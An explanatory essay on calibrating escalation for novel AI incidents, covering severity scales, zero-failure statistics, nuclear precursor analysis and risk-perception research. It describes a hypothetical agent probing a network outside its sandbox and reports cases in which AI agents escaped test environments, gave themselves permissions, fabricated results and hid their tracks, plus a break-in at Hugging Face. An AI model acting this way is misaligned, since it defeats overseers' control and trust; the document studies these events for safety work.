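# How Organizations With No Incident History Calibrate Their Response to Novel AI Incidents

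## Incidents, severity levels and what calibration means

Incident response is the work of noticing that something has gone wrong in a system, judging how bad it is, containing the damage and learning from the incident. Firefighters set up a standard system for it in 1968 to manage wildfires, and technology companies later adapted that system to computer failures, according to Google's *Incident Response*. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are now adapting it again to kinds of failure that few of them have experienced.

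Organizations need to react strongly to grave events and mildly to trivial ones. Calibration is how closely the severity an organization assigns matches the severity the evidence warranted, measured over many events. Most organizations improve their calibration by handling cases. An organization that has never had a serious AI incident must still decide which warning signs justify stopping work, waking an executive or calling a government, but it has no cases of its own to check those decisions against.

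An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits people have set for it. A serious incident is grave enough to call for a response from the whole organization or from a government. Others define these terms differently, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes events that nearly did. Legislators have written narrower definitions.

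### From alert to review

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. The agent has a programming exercise to finish inside a closed test environment. At 2:10 a.m., a monitoring program detects connection requests from the agent to dozens of addresses on the company's internal network, which the agent should not be able to see. The program alerts the engineer on call.

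So far, she has an event. In computer security, the word covers any observable occurrence that involves computing equipment, including both routine logins and break-ins. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's guidance on the subject, advises organizations to declare an incident only when an event meets criteria they have already defined. So the engineer first has to find out what the scan is. A colleague may have given the agent a diagnostic tool without telling anyone, the monitor may have mislabeled another machine's traffic, or the agent may have found a hole in the test environment, and all three would look the same on her screen.

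Detection sometimes begins with a person rather than an automated monitor. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Next she assigns the event a severity level, a grade on a fixed scale that determines who responds and how fast. PagerDuty, a software company, published its *Severity Levels* scale for others to adapt. It has five levels, with the lowest number for the most serious events.

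| Level | What qualifies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | A critical failure for a large number of customers, or a flaw that exposes their data | An incident commander takes charge; executives and the public hear of it |
| SEV-2 | A critical problem for many customers, or anything else an employee thinks needs the full process | An incident commander takes charge |
| SEV-3 | Partial loss of function, or a problem likely to become a SEV-2 if nobody acts | Urgent call to the team that owns the service |
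| SEV-4 | A minor fault that leaves the product usable | Low-urgency call to the same team |
| SEV-5 | A cosmetic bug | A ticket in the queue |

The scan fits this scale badly. PagerDuty encourages companies to define their own levels in measurable terms, usually the percentage of users affected, and an agent loose on an internal network in the middle of the night scores zero by that measure. Two of the vaguer clauses do apply. One covers problems likely to grow, and the other covers anything an employee thinks needs the full process. Both depend on the engineer's judgment at the moment when she knows least. PagerDuty tells staff who hesitate between two levels to take the higher one and leave the argument for the review, so she chooses SEV-2.

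That grade obliges her to escalate, which means passing an event to people with more authority or moving to a stronger response. (Nelson and colleagues use "elevation" for involving senior managers, but everyday usage doesn't distinguish it from escalation.) Organizations that prepare for this write down triggers, which are observable conditions that require escalation. The threshold is the level of evidence or harm at which a trigger takes effect. Google Cloud gives an example from maintaining online services, where each service has an "error budget", the amount of failure it is allowed over a period. When a service has used up 30 days' budget and nobody has found the cause, the engineers block new releases. At 90 days' budget, they ask the executives for more staff. Both cases have the same trigger, an exhausted budget with no known cause, but different thresholds. The company in the example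 might use the trigger "an agent under test contacts a machine outside its environment". It would still have to choose a threshold, such as one attempt, fifty attempts, or one attempt that gets an answer.

AI developers also use "threshold" in another sense. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A model can cross one during testing without an incident, and an agent far below one can still cause an incident, for example if it accesses a network it should not be on.

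The engineer calls the head of security, who can stop the agent at once or watch it for ten minutes to learn what it is looking for. Nelson and colleagues describe the same trade-off with human intruders, where watching them improves the investigation but delays the return to normal. There are more options for a model that customers already use. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) listed measures that range from blocking single users and limiting how often anyone may query the model, through removing features and banning particular uses, to withdrawing the model. In a scenario they invented, a company raises its hourly limit on queries and finds that political operatives and spies are using the extra capacity. The company keeps the model running but restores the old limit, exempts customers such as emergency services, and tells the relevant agencies. O'Brien and colleagues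 included milder measures partly to make it easier for developers to act as a precaution.

In the example, the head of security stops the agent, and over the following days the team reviews what happened and checks whether the grade was right. Suppose the team learns from the logs that the hole was real, that one of the addresses belonged to a badly protected server full of customer records, and that the agent had not yet reached it. That is a near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. The scan may also be a precursor, an event that forms part of a known path to a serious incident. An organization counts precursors to estimate how likely the whole path is. Here the path would run from a hole in the test environment to stolen customer data, and the agent got partway along it.

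Aviation and other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI. In its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, separates responding to an incident from formally reporting it to a government. It recommends voluntary channels for near misses and precursors that fall below the reporting threshold. This is reasonable, because too many minor reports can obscure the major ones. But it means other organizations see some of the most useful evidence for calibration only if its owner chooses to share it.

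### False alarms and misses

The engineer could have made two kinds of error. A false alarm is escalating an event that did not need it, and a miss is failing to escalate one that did. Given the same evidence, a lower threshold for escalation leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

An organization can easily avoid all misses by escalating every alert, or all false alarms by escalating none. Suppose two companies each handle 200 alerts in a year, of which three deserve escalation. The first escalates all 200 and has 197 false alarms, while the second escalates none and has three misses. Both are badly calibrated because their grades don't indicate how severe an event is. The first company also has the burden of checking every alert. Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against this burden will get harder as AI systems grow.

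An organization can be well calibrated even if one of the two errors is more common than the other. A miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, and PagerDuty deliberately accepts extra false alarms by taking the higher level. This does little damage as long as someone regrades the event once the facts are known. Otherwise the inflated grades become the record, and the organization loses track of how severe its events were.

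Sometimes a careful person misses an incident because of the rule they are applying. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for international coordination and applied them to ten incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents called for escalation, two called for a lesser alert and three could be discarded. One of the lesser alerts concerned a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed. The harm done rated only 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but would have rated 4 or 5 had anyone exploited the flaw, and only a criterion written specifically for near misses caught it. The researchers applied their own criteria to cases they had picked themselves, so the exercise cannot give an error rate, but it does show how a rule based only on harm already done can miss an event like the engineer's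 scan.

### Decisions and outcomes

The example could have ended differently. Suppose the review had found that a colleague had installed a diagnostic tool, the agent had used it as intended, and there was no hole. The engineer would then have woken her boss and discarded half a night's testing over a false alarm.

She was justified in escalating. Whether an event needed escalation depends on the evidence that people had, or could quickly have got, when they decided. At a quarter past two she could not tell the harmless explanation from the dangerous one, and stopping the test did little harm. If a note about the tool had been in the test log and she had not looked, her escalation would have been a false alarm in the sense that matters for calibration. By the same standard, an engineer who silences the alert and goes back to sleep has made a bad decision even if nothing turns out to be wrong.

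Google published a real case of this second kind. On May 22, 2017, a developer on call for the company's smart speaker, Google Home, noticed that a new software version was fetching voice-recognition files every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He halted the release, which had reached 25% of users. A colleague attributed the problem to a known bug and the release resumed, but that bug explained only some of the traffic. When the release reached every device on Saturday, June 3, the speakers exceeded their limit on the company's servers, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. On Sunday the support team raised the bug to top priority, but nobody declared an incident. The failures ended that afternoon when a manager raised the limit.

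Google's reviewers noted that the affair ended "without major calamity" but still faulted the team for not declaring an incident when the problem first appeared. They reasoned that formally managed incidents get resolved faster, a claim based on the company's experience rather than a controlled comparison. The known bug is the detail that carries over to AI. The first developer saw the signal and acted on it, but the team then dropped its caution because it had a familiar explanation that was partly true.

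### Why thresholds usually correct themselves

The Google team at least found out within two weeks. Such feedback is normally how a threshold gets corrected. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein concluded that the worth of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler add that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

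A bank's fraud team has both conditions. If it holds 1,000 payments in a week and 100 prove fraudulent, it has a base rate, the share of examined cases that are bad, of one in ten. It learns of its false alarms when honest customers complain about held payments, and of its misses when other customers find money gone. If it moves the threshold on Monday, it can see the effect by the end of the month. A nurse who sorts patients in an emergency department learns in much the same way, when some of those she sent to the waiting room get worse. Gomez and colleagues point out that financial firms also escalate when fraud losses rise beyond a set tolerance above their usual level, which they can do only because they know what that level is.

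Suppose the company with the agent sees 50 unexplained events like the scan each year, and one in a thousand would become a serious incident if left alone. On average, it would wait twenty years for the first. Until then, nearly all its feedback would concern false alarms, because every escalation would end with somebody explaining why the event was harmless, and staff would have no serious case to show them what a miss looks like. Waiting twenty years wouldn't help much either, because developers replace their models far more often than that, and what staff learned about one agent may not hold for the next. The company can run a drill, a rehearsed response to an invented event, around a table or on live systems, but the author of the drill decides in advance how severe the event is.

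Computer security once had a similar but less severe shortage of incidents to learn from. Nelson and colleagues write that when the US government published the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, incidents were relatively rare and teams usually closed them within a day or two. Incidents now happen often, which gives organizations a steady supply of cases to learn from, but they are expensive and recovery can take weeks or months.

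### Who faces the problem, and the record before summer 2026

Developers see most warning signs first, but government agencies and companies that use AI also have to judge them. The European Union's AI Office and national authorities receive reports of serious incidents. California's law directs reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has more experience with earthquakes and wildfires. Most companies that use AI also have little experience with AI incidents. In a survey for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 8% of organizations reported any AI incident in 2025, the same share as the year before.

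Many AI incidents occurred worldwide. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the OECD's automated count of news reports peaked at 435 in January 2026. Stanford HAI's examples are a chatbot that praised Hitler, fraudsters who used fake video of a Chinese actor to court his fans, and cloned websites of a bankrupt fabric retailer. By July 2026, the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement on research priorities in AI safety, put the number of users affected by safety incidents in the millions.

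These counts are poorly suited to estimating a base rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an incident database cannot measure risk unless one also knows how many systems are in use and what share of incidents is reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns against reading missing data as an absence of harm.

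The counts are also of little use for understanding the events that safety rules were mainly written to catch, such as mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that escape human control. Few such events were on record, though the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues tested include a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI and an alleged plot to make ricin. For the rest, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had to rely on laboratory studies, modeling and theory in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In February they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In May the Frontier Model Forum was still writing about what would happen "if and when" a major incident came. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

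## What a record with no serious incidents can tell

Until an organization has its first serious incident, its main evidence about its own risk is a record of things going right. People often take such a record as stronger evidence of safety than it is. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) begins with a 2013 broadcast by the Canadian network CBC, in which a proponent called the safety of some gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site.

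Statisticians call estimating a rate from a record with no incidents a zero-numerator problem, because the observed frequency is zero divided by the number of trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the examples of a surgeon's perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatal accident. A rate of zero fits such data better than any other value, but it is a poor estimate because it would be the same whether the airline had made ten flights or ten million.

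Suppose an AI developer has run 400 test campaigns, each a batch of tasks for one agent in a closed environment. No agent has broken out, that is, gained access to a machine outside the environment. The developer plans 4,000 campaigns for next year and wants to know how many break-outs to prepare for.

### How high the risk could be

If the chance of a break-out in one campaign is p, the chance of n campaigns in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, the developer would have had about one chance in 800 million of getting through 400 campaigns without a break-out, so it can dismiss that value. If p were 0.1%, the chance would have been 67%, so the 400 campaigns are hardly evidence against that value.

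To get an upper bound, one looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have been a 1 in 20 stroke of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", the upper 95% confidence bound on an event's probability is about 3/n after n trials without the event. For 400 campaigns the bound is 0.75%, or 30 break-outs in the next 4,000 campaigns.

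The bound marks roughly where the data begin to count against higher rates, and is not a forecast. With few trials, it is very high. A table by Razzaghi shows that an event with a 5% chance of happening in each trial has a 36% chance of never happening in 20 trials.

### Single estimates and the priors behind them

A developer that has to budget for staff or insurance needs a best guess as well as a bound. The oldest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in the 18th century estimated the chance of an event in the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), after s events in n trials. With no events in 400 campaigns, the estimate is 1/402, or about 0.25%, which implies about 10 break-outs in 4,000 campaigns.

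Laplace's rule is equivalent to assuming, before the first trial, that one has already seen one event and one non-event. This assumption is a choice of prior, a probability distribution that describes what one believes about *p* before seeing the data. Beta distributions are convenient priors with two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act like having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* imaginary trials. After *n* real trials with no event, the estimate becomes *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Laplace's rule sets both parameters to 1. The statistician Harold Jeffreys argued for setting both to ½, which gives 0.5/401, or about 0.125%, and 5 break-outs.

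Razzaghi describes another estimate, which analysts use in explosives testing. They set (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.5 instead of 0.05 to find the rate p at which a clean record would have had a 50% chance of occurring.

| Method | Break-outs per campaign | Expected in 4,000 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Jeffreys | 0.125% | 5 |
| Even bet | 0.17% | 7 |
| Laplace | 0.25% | 10 |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 0.75% | 30 |

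Every row uses the same 400 campaigns. The choice between Laplace and Jeffreys seldom matters much when events have occurred, because the real events soon outnumber the imaginary ones. This record has no real events, so the numerator is only the one event (Laplace) or half event (Jeffreys) that the statistician added. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective.

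Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object to these formulas for a different reason. Analysts often turn to a special formula only after seeing zero events, so the choice of method depends on the data and its merits are hard to assess. They propose a single procedure for all cases, based on the probability that a future sample of the same size would contain no more events than the present one. The procedure selects the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. They argue that three of the standard approaches to zero-event data are "unduly pessimistic". That complaint is fair for an engineer deciding whether a part is good enough, but a developer deciding how many people to keep on call may prefer some pessimism, depending on the consequences of each kind of error.

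Winkler and colleagues prefer replacing the prior to refining the formula. The Laplace and Jeffreys priors both put half their weight on values of p above 50%, but a developer that expected most of its campaigns to end in a break-out would never have started testing. Their own example is a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. They instead based the prior on the old agent's record, allowed that the new one might be up to five times as dangerous, and got an upper value of 0.11%.

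The AI developer could do the same if others shared their records. Suppose other companies had seen 2 break-outs in 1,000 campaigns. If the developer considers those campaigns fully comparable to its own, it adds its 400 clean ones, gets 2 break-outs in 1,400 campaigns, and expects about 6 break-outs next year. If it gives them only a tenth of the weight, it counts them as 0.2 break-outs in 100 campaigns, gets 0.2 in 500 after adding its own, and expects between one and two. The developer still has to judge how much weight to give the other companies' campaigns, but colleagues can dispute this judgment with facts about those companies' agents and safeguards.

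An average also doesn't show how much the outcome could vary. Under the Jeffreys prior, the developer expects 5 break-outs in 4,000 campaigns but has about a 30% chance of seeing none. Under Laplace's prior, the chance of none is 9%. Winkler and colleagues therefore advise analysts to report the whole distribution and to be "candid" instead of "conservative".

Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, so the chance that she really had it depended heavily on how often the test gives a false positive, and it had never given one. Using the rule of three's bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false-positive rate gives a chance below 2% that she was ill. Winkler and colleagues drew on what experts knew about the test, put the rate at 1 in 14,000,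 and got about 5%. Cautiously assuming a high false-positive rate had therefore made the child's illness look less likely. A developer faces the same problem when a monitor that has never raised a false alarm goes off for the first time.

### When the trials are no longer alike

The arithmetic holds only if every campaign has the same chance of a break-out and no campaign affects another. AI testing rarely meets either condition for long.

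Suppose the developer replaced its model last month, and only 40 of the 400 campaigns involved the new one. Based on those 40 alone, the upper bound rises from 0.75% to 7.5%, or 300 break-outs in 4,000 campaigns. The older 360 campaigns are still some evidence about the new model, but how much depends on how it differs from the old one, which the developer can't learn from the campaigns themselves. If the developer also gives its agents a web browser for the first time, it has no trials of what an agent might do with one.

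The number of agents matters as much as their abilities. Each past campaign used one agent. If each of next year's campaigns uses 100, and each agent has a 0.75% chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one breaks out in a given campaign is 1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰, or 53%. This assumes that the agents work separately. If they can share what they find, they can all use a hole that one of them discovers.

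The count of zero may also be wrong. If the monitors catch only half of all break-outs, a clean record over 400 campaigns gives an upper bound of 1.5%, twice the original figure. The record can also count a campaign as clean when somebody cut it short. When the head of security stopped the agent that was scanning the internal network, that campaign was recorded as having no serious incident, although nobody knows how it would have ended.

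Engineers who redesign physical equipment have the same difficulty, and some have found a way to keep using part of their old data. *Empirical Bayes Estimates of Development Reliability for One Shot Devices* describes a device that has to work the one time it is used. The manufacturer had changed the design substantially, so the old version's overall success rate no longer applied. Quigley, Bedford and Walls divided failures into 31 basic types and asked the engineers whether the redesign had altered each one. For 23 of the 31, records from earlier designs were still relevant.

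For types of failure that had never occurred, the researchers avoided an estimate of zero by also using data from the other types. Each estimate is a weighted average of the type's own rate and the average rate of the whole group, and the type's own rate gains weight as trials accumulate. If a type of failure has not occurred in 100 trials, the group average is 1%, and that average has the same weight as 100 trials, the estimate is 0.5%. The researchers warn that an analyst could abuse this method by adding very rare failures to the group to lower its average.

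A developer could split the chance of a break-out into parts in the same way. The chance that an employee leaves a password in a shared folder does not depend on which model is running, so years of old records can help estimate it, but the chance that an agent finds and uses the password depends heavily on the model. In the device study, the failures that contributed most to unreliability had no historical data, and reviewers had already raised concerns about the design changes involved. If AI systems are similar, developers will have the most records for the parts of the problem that contribute least to the risk.

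### What nuclear regulators learn from precursors

Precursors are more common than the events they can lead to, so analysts can use them to estimate how likely those events are. Gelman (2005) illustrates this with the chance that a single vote decides a US presidential election. There have been only about fifty elections, too few to estimate that chance by counting, and purely theoretical models gave silly answers. He and his colleagues used theory to lay out the steps that lead to a decisive vote, then used data to estimate the probability of key steps.

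The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analyzed precursors to reactor accidents for over four decades. A review committee recommended this in 1978. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and published its first major report in 1982.

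The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency pump, and discard about 85%. For the rest, an NRC analyst enters the failures that happened into a computer model of that plant. The analyst then calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that enough of the remaining safeguards would also have failed for the reactor core to suffer damage. If equipment was broken but was not needed during that time, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

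The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if it carried at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. An event is an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress, at one in 1,000. When the South Texas plant lost outside power in July 2024, its emergency generators and pumps started as they should, and the NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million. The NRC put the chance at 40% for a 1975 event at Browns Ferry in Alabama, when an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables that controlled the safety systems.

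Analysts also look for faults that overlapped in time. Two emergency generators can each be out of order for a few days a year without much danger, but it is much more dangerous if both are out at once. Similarly, an AI developer would want to know whether its monitoring was down for maintenance the same week its test environment had a vulnerability.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 operator reports. Analysts examined 24 of them closely and judged nine to be precursors. They added a tenth, a generator failure that the plant's operator had not reported in this way. The program counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since it began. On the NRC's July 2024 list, the most recent significant precursor dates from 2002, when workers found corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio.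 The list also includes an event at Three Mile Island's second reactor in April 1978, the year before its accident, when relief valves failed to close properly. The NRC puts the chance of core damage from that event at 6 in 1,000.

Two of the 74 precursors account for about 65% of the total risk, so a simple count would have hidden where most of the risk lay. Counts are also erratic at any one site. South Texas had one precursor on record, from 1993, before it had three in 2024. The National Academy of Engineering notes that the program's main purpose is to measure the risk from all US plants together. A single AI company that tracked only its own precursors would get similarly erratic counts.

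The NRC takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that its oversight works, but the numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in three years, as many as in the worst three years of the program's history, and the NRC's test still found no statistically significant trend. The NRC has also used the count to set a limit, with a strategic goal of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999).

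Analysts can only calculate the chance of accidents whose paths they have modeled. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models in 2017 and high winds by 2020. Most of the models still leave out fires inside the plant, which caused the worst event on the NRC's list, so analysts have to estimate fire risk separately. Reactors change slowly, and engineers have mapped their failures for half a century, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent gets from a hole in a test environment to a serious incident.

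### Twenty precursors at 1 in 50

The arithmetic is still easy to apply to AI incidents. Suppose the developer logs 20 precursors a year, each an event in which an agent finds a hole in its environment and starts to explore the network beyond. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a serious incident, the developer should expect 20 × 1/50 = 0.4 serious incidents a year, or one every two and a half years. The chance of at least one in any given year is about a third. At this level of risk, a developer would still have about a 30% chance of going three years without a serious incident, so a short clean record is only weak evidence against the estimate.

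The count of precursors is more reliable than the estimate that 1 in 50 turns serious. If precursors arrive at random, a count of 20 is compatible with a true average of about 12 to 31 a year, an error of less than a factor of two. The 1 in 50 might really be 1 in 10 or 1 in 500, which would mean two serious incidents a year or one every 25 years. It is also an average across precursors. If one of the 20 had a 30% chance of turning serious and the other 19 had a 0.5% chance each, the expected total would still be about 0.4 serious incidents a year, but that one precursor would account for about three quarters of the risk. Two precursors similarly accounted for most of the risk in the NRC's data.

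The 1 in 50 can come from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. Quigley and colleagues used it for the failure types that had no relevant records. Engineers preferred to talk about numbers of devices, so the researchers asked each one how many failures to expect in 100 devices, or in 1,000 or 10,000 for rarer faults. Then they asked what number would be surprisingly low and what number would be disappointing, and treated the three answers as the 50%, 5% and 95% points of a probability distribution. The customer's staff were uncomfortable giving estimates, so nearly all the judgments came from the company that made the device. An AI developer that asks only its own engineers would have the same conflict of interest.

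The organizer can partly check the experts' estimates with test questions whose answers she knows and they do not, such as how many of last month's 200 trial agents found a planted password. If an expert's 5% and 95% points are well judged, the true answer should fall between them about 18 times in 20. If it does so only ten times, the expert's ranges are too narrow, and the organizer can widen them or give that expert less weight. But the test questions all concern small, frequent events. An expert may judge those well and still be badly wrong about the last step to a serious incident, which the expert has never seen.

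Red-team trials, in which testers deliberately create the conditions for an attack, give more direct evidence. The developer could rebuild the environment with the hole left open, put a decoy server behind it, and run the agent 200 times. If the agent reaches the decoy four times, the estimated chance that it does so in a given run is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. At 20 precursors a year, that means between 0.1 and 1 serious incident a year. If the agent never reaches the decoy, the developer can apply the rule of three again, which gives an upper limit of 1.5%, or 0.3 serious incidents a year.

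These intervals account only for sampling error, but the replica may also differ from the real network, and the agent may behave differently in it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) raise this objection to laboratory tests of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers did not intend. They argue that such tests may show behavior that does not occur in real use, so they search public sources for actual cases.

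Splitting the path into steps helps show what the experts or testers are estimating. The 1 in 50 might combine a 1 in 5 chance that the agent finds a working password with a 1 in 10 chance that the monitors then fail to stop it. Multiplying the two is correct only if the 1 in 10 applies to agents that have already found a password, which are probably the more capable ones. If the monitors miss half of those agents, the combined chance rises to 1 in 10, and the developer should expect two serious incidents a year instead of 0.4.

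### METR's 44 incidents

The other input, the number of precursors, should be easier to obtain, since a company can count its own. For the industry as a whole, the closest thing to a list is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. It contains 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for a report it published in May 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions agents that escaped test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to cover their tracks.

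METR rates each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In 25 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five cases, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, placed the cases within each tier, although seven of the cases come from Anthropic's published assessment of that same model.

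Many of these cases would qualify as precursors, and METR marks those that came close to what an agent would need to do to set up a copy of itself outside its developer's control. But METR does not report how many tasks the agents attempted, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the 44 cases. The agents would have misbehaved in about one task in 230 if they had attempted 10,000 tasks, but in about one in 230,000 if they had attempted 10 million. For the same reason, a longer list next year could mean that agents were behaving worse, that companies had given them more work, or that METR had looked harder.

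The cases can't support comparisons between developers either. Anthropic's own documents supplied 21 of the 44 cases and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. The Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) uses two invented sectors of airspace to show how misleading such shares can be. Climbing and descending account for 70% of incidents in the Blue sector and 50% in the Red sector, but they take up 70% of flight time in Blue and only 10% in Red. Relative to flight time, those maneuvers produce five times their share of incidents in Red, yet most workshop audiences pick Blue as the more worrying sector.

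The 44 cases are also not a representative sample of misbehavior. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating, so the list probably overstates how serious a typical case is. It could also understate how serious the worst cases are. METR reports that no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and that routine monitoring could therefore have caught every case. That is partly because an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

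Aviation makes up for having few accidents by pooling data from many airlines and by studying ordinary flights as well as failures, which also provides the denominators for calculating rates. METR asked AI companies for something similar after the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder, it wants them to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would rerun the models in similar situations to see whether an agent would have gone further under other circumstances, which is directly relevant to a figure like the 1 in 50. They would also search the training data for similar behavior and how often it occurred. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

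## How inexperience distorts judgement of rare hazards

An engineer who gets an alert at two in the morning will probably rely on her impression of how dangerous such alerts are, rather than calculate an upper bound or look up a count of precursors. That impression comes partly from alerts she has handled and partly from what she has read. In experiments, these two sources often have opposite effects on how people judge risk.

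### Stated odds and sampled outcomes

A doctor and a parent can have the same figures about a vaccine and still disagree about it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes a high fever in up to 1 child in 1,000 and a seizure in about 1 in 14,000. The parent knows only these numbers, but the doctor has also vaccinated many children and has probably seen few or no bad reactions, so the risk may seem smaller to her.

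To test whether the source of the knowledge matters, the researchers asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of options. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each click showed them a random outcome from that option. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money. Four of the six problems offered a choice between a risky option and a certain one.

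| Risky option | Certain option | Took the risk after reading the odds | Took the risk after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 points | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 points | Lose 3 points | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 points | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 points | 36% | 88% |

The first row most closely resembles an organization's problem. The certain loss of 3 points is like the loss from stopping a test, and the 10% chance of losing 32 points is like the risk of a serious incident. The risky option is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Most students who had read the odds avoided it, but most of those who had sampled took it.

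In all four rows, the students who had sampled gave less weight to the rarer outcome, which in the 80% rows is the 20% chance of neither winning nor losing anything. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people who read the odds choose as if unlikely outcomes were more likely than stated. Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learn from experience do the opposite, choosing as if unlikely outcomes were less likely than they are.

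Small samples explain much of the difference. The students typically clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss. With larger samples, people are still more likely to see the loss too rarely than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from the same option, about 392 will see the loss at most once, 285 will see it twice (the correct proportion), and 323 will see it more often.

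The students' choices reflected what they had seen. In the first problem in the table, all 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than its odds implied took the risk, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between people who were told the odds and people who learned them by sampling was about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure, which is smaller than in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a certain one, and in those choices it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Deciding whether to stop a test is roughly that kind of choice, because the consequences of stopping are fairly predictable.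 When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they stopped before seeing every possible outcome in 36% of trials.

### Unlucky samples or poor judgment

A student who draws seven harmless outcomes and concludes that the option is harmless has been misled by the sample. Researchers have argued for years about whether people also give a rare outcome too little weight when they see it at its true rate. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap, according to Barron and Ursino (2013), who argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that it is not the whole explanation.

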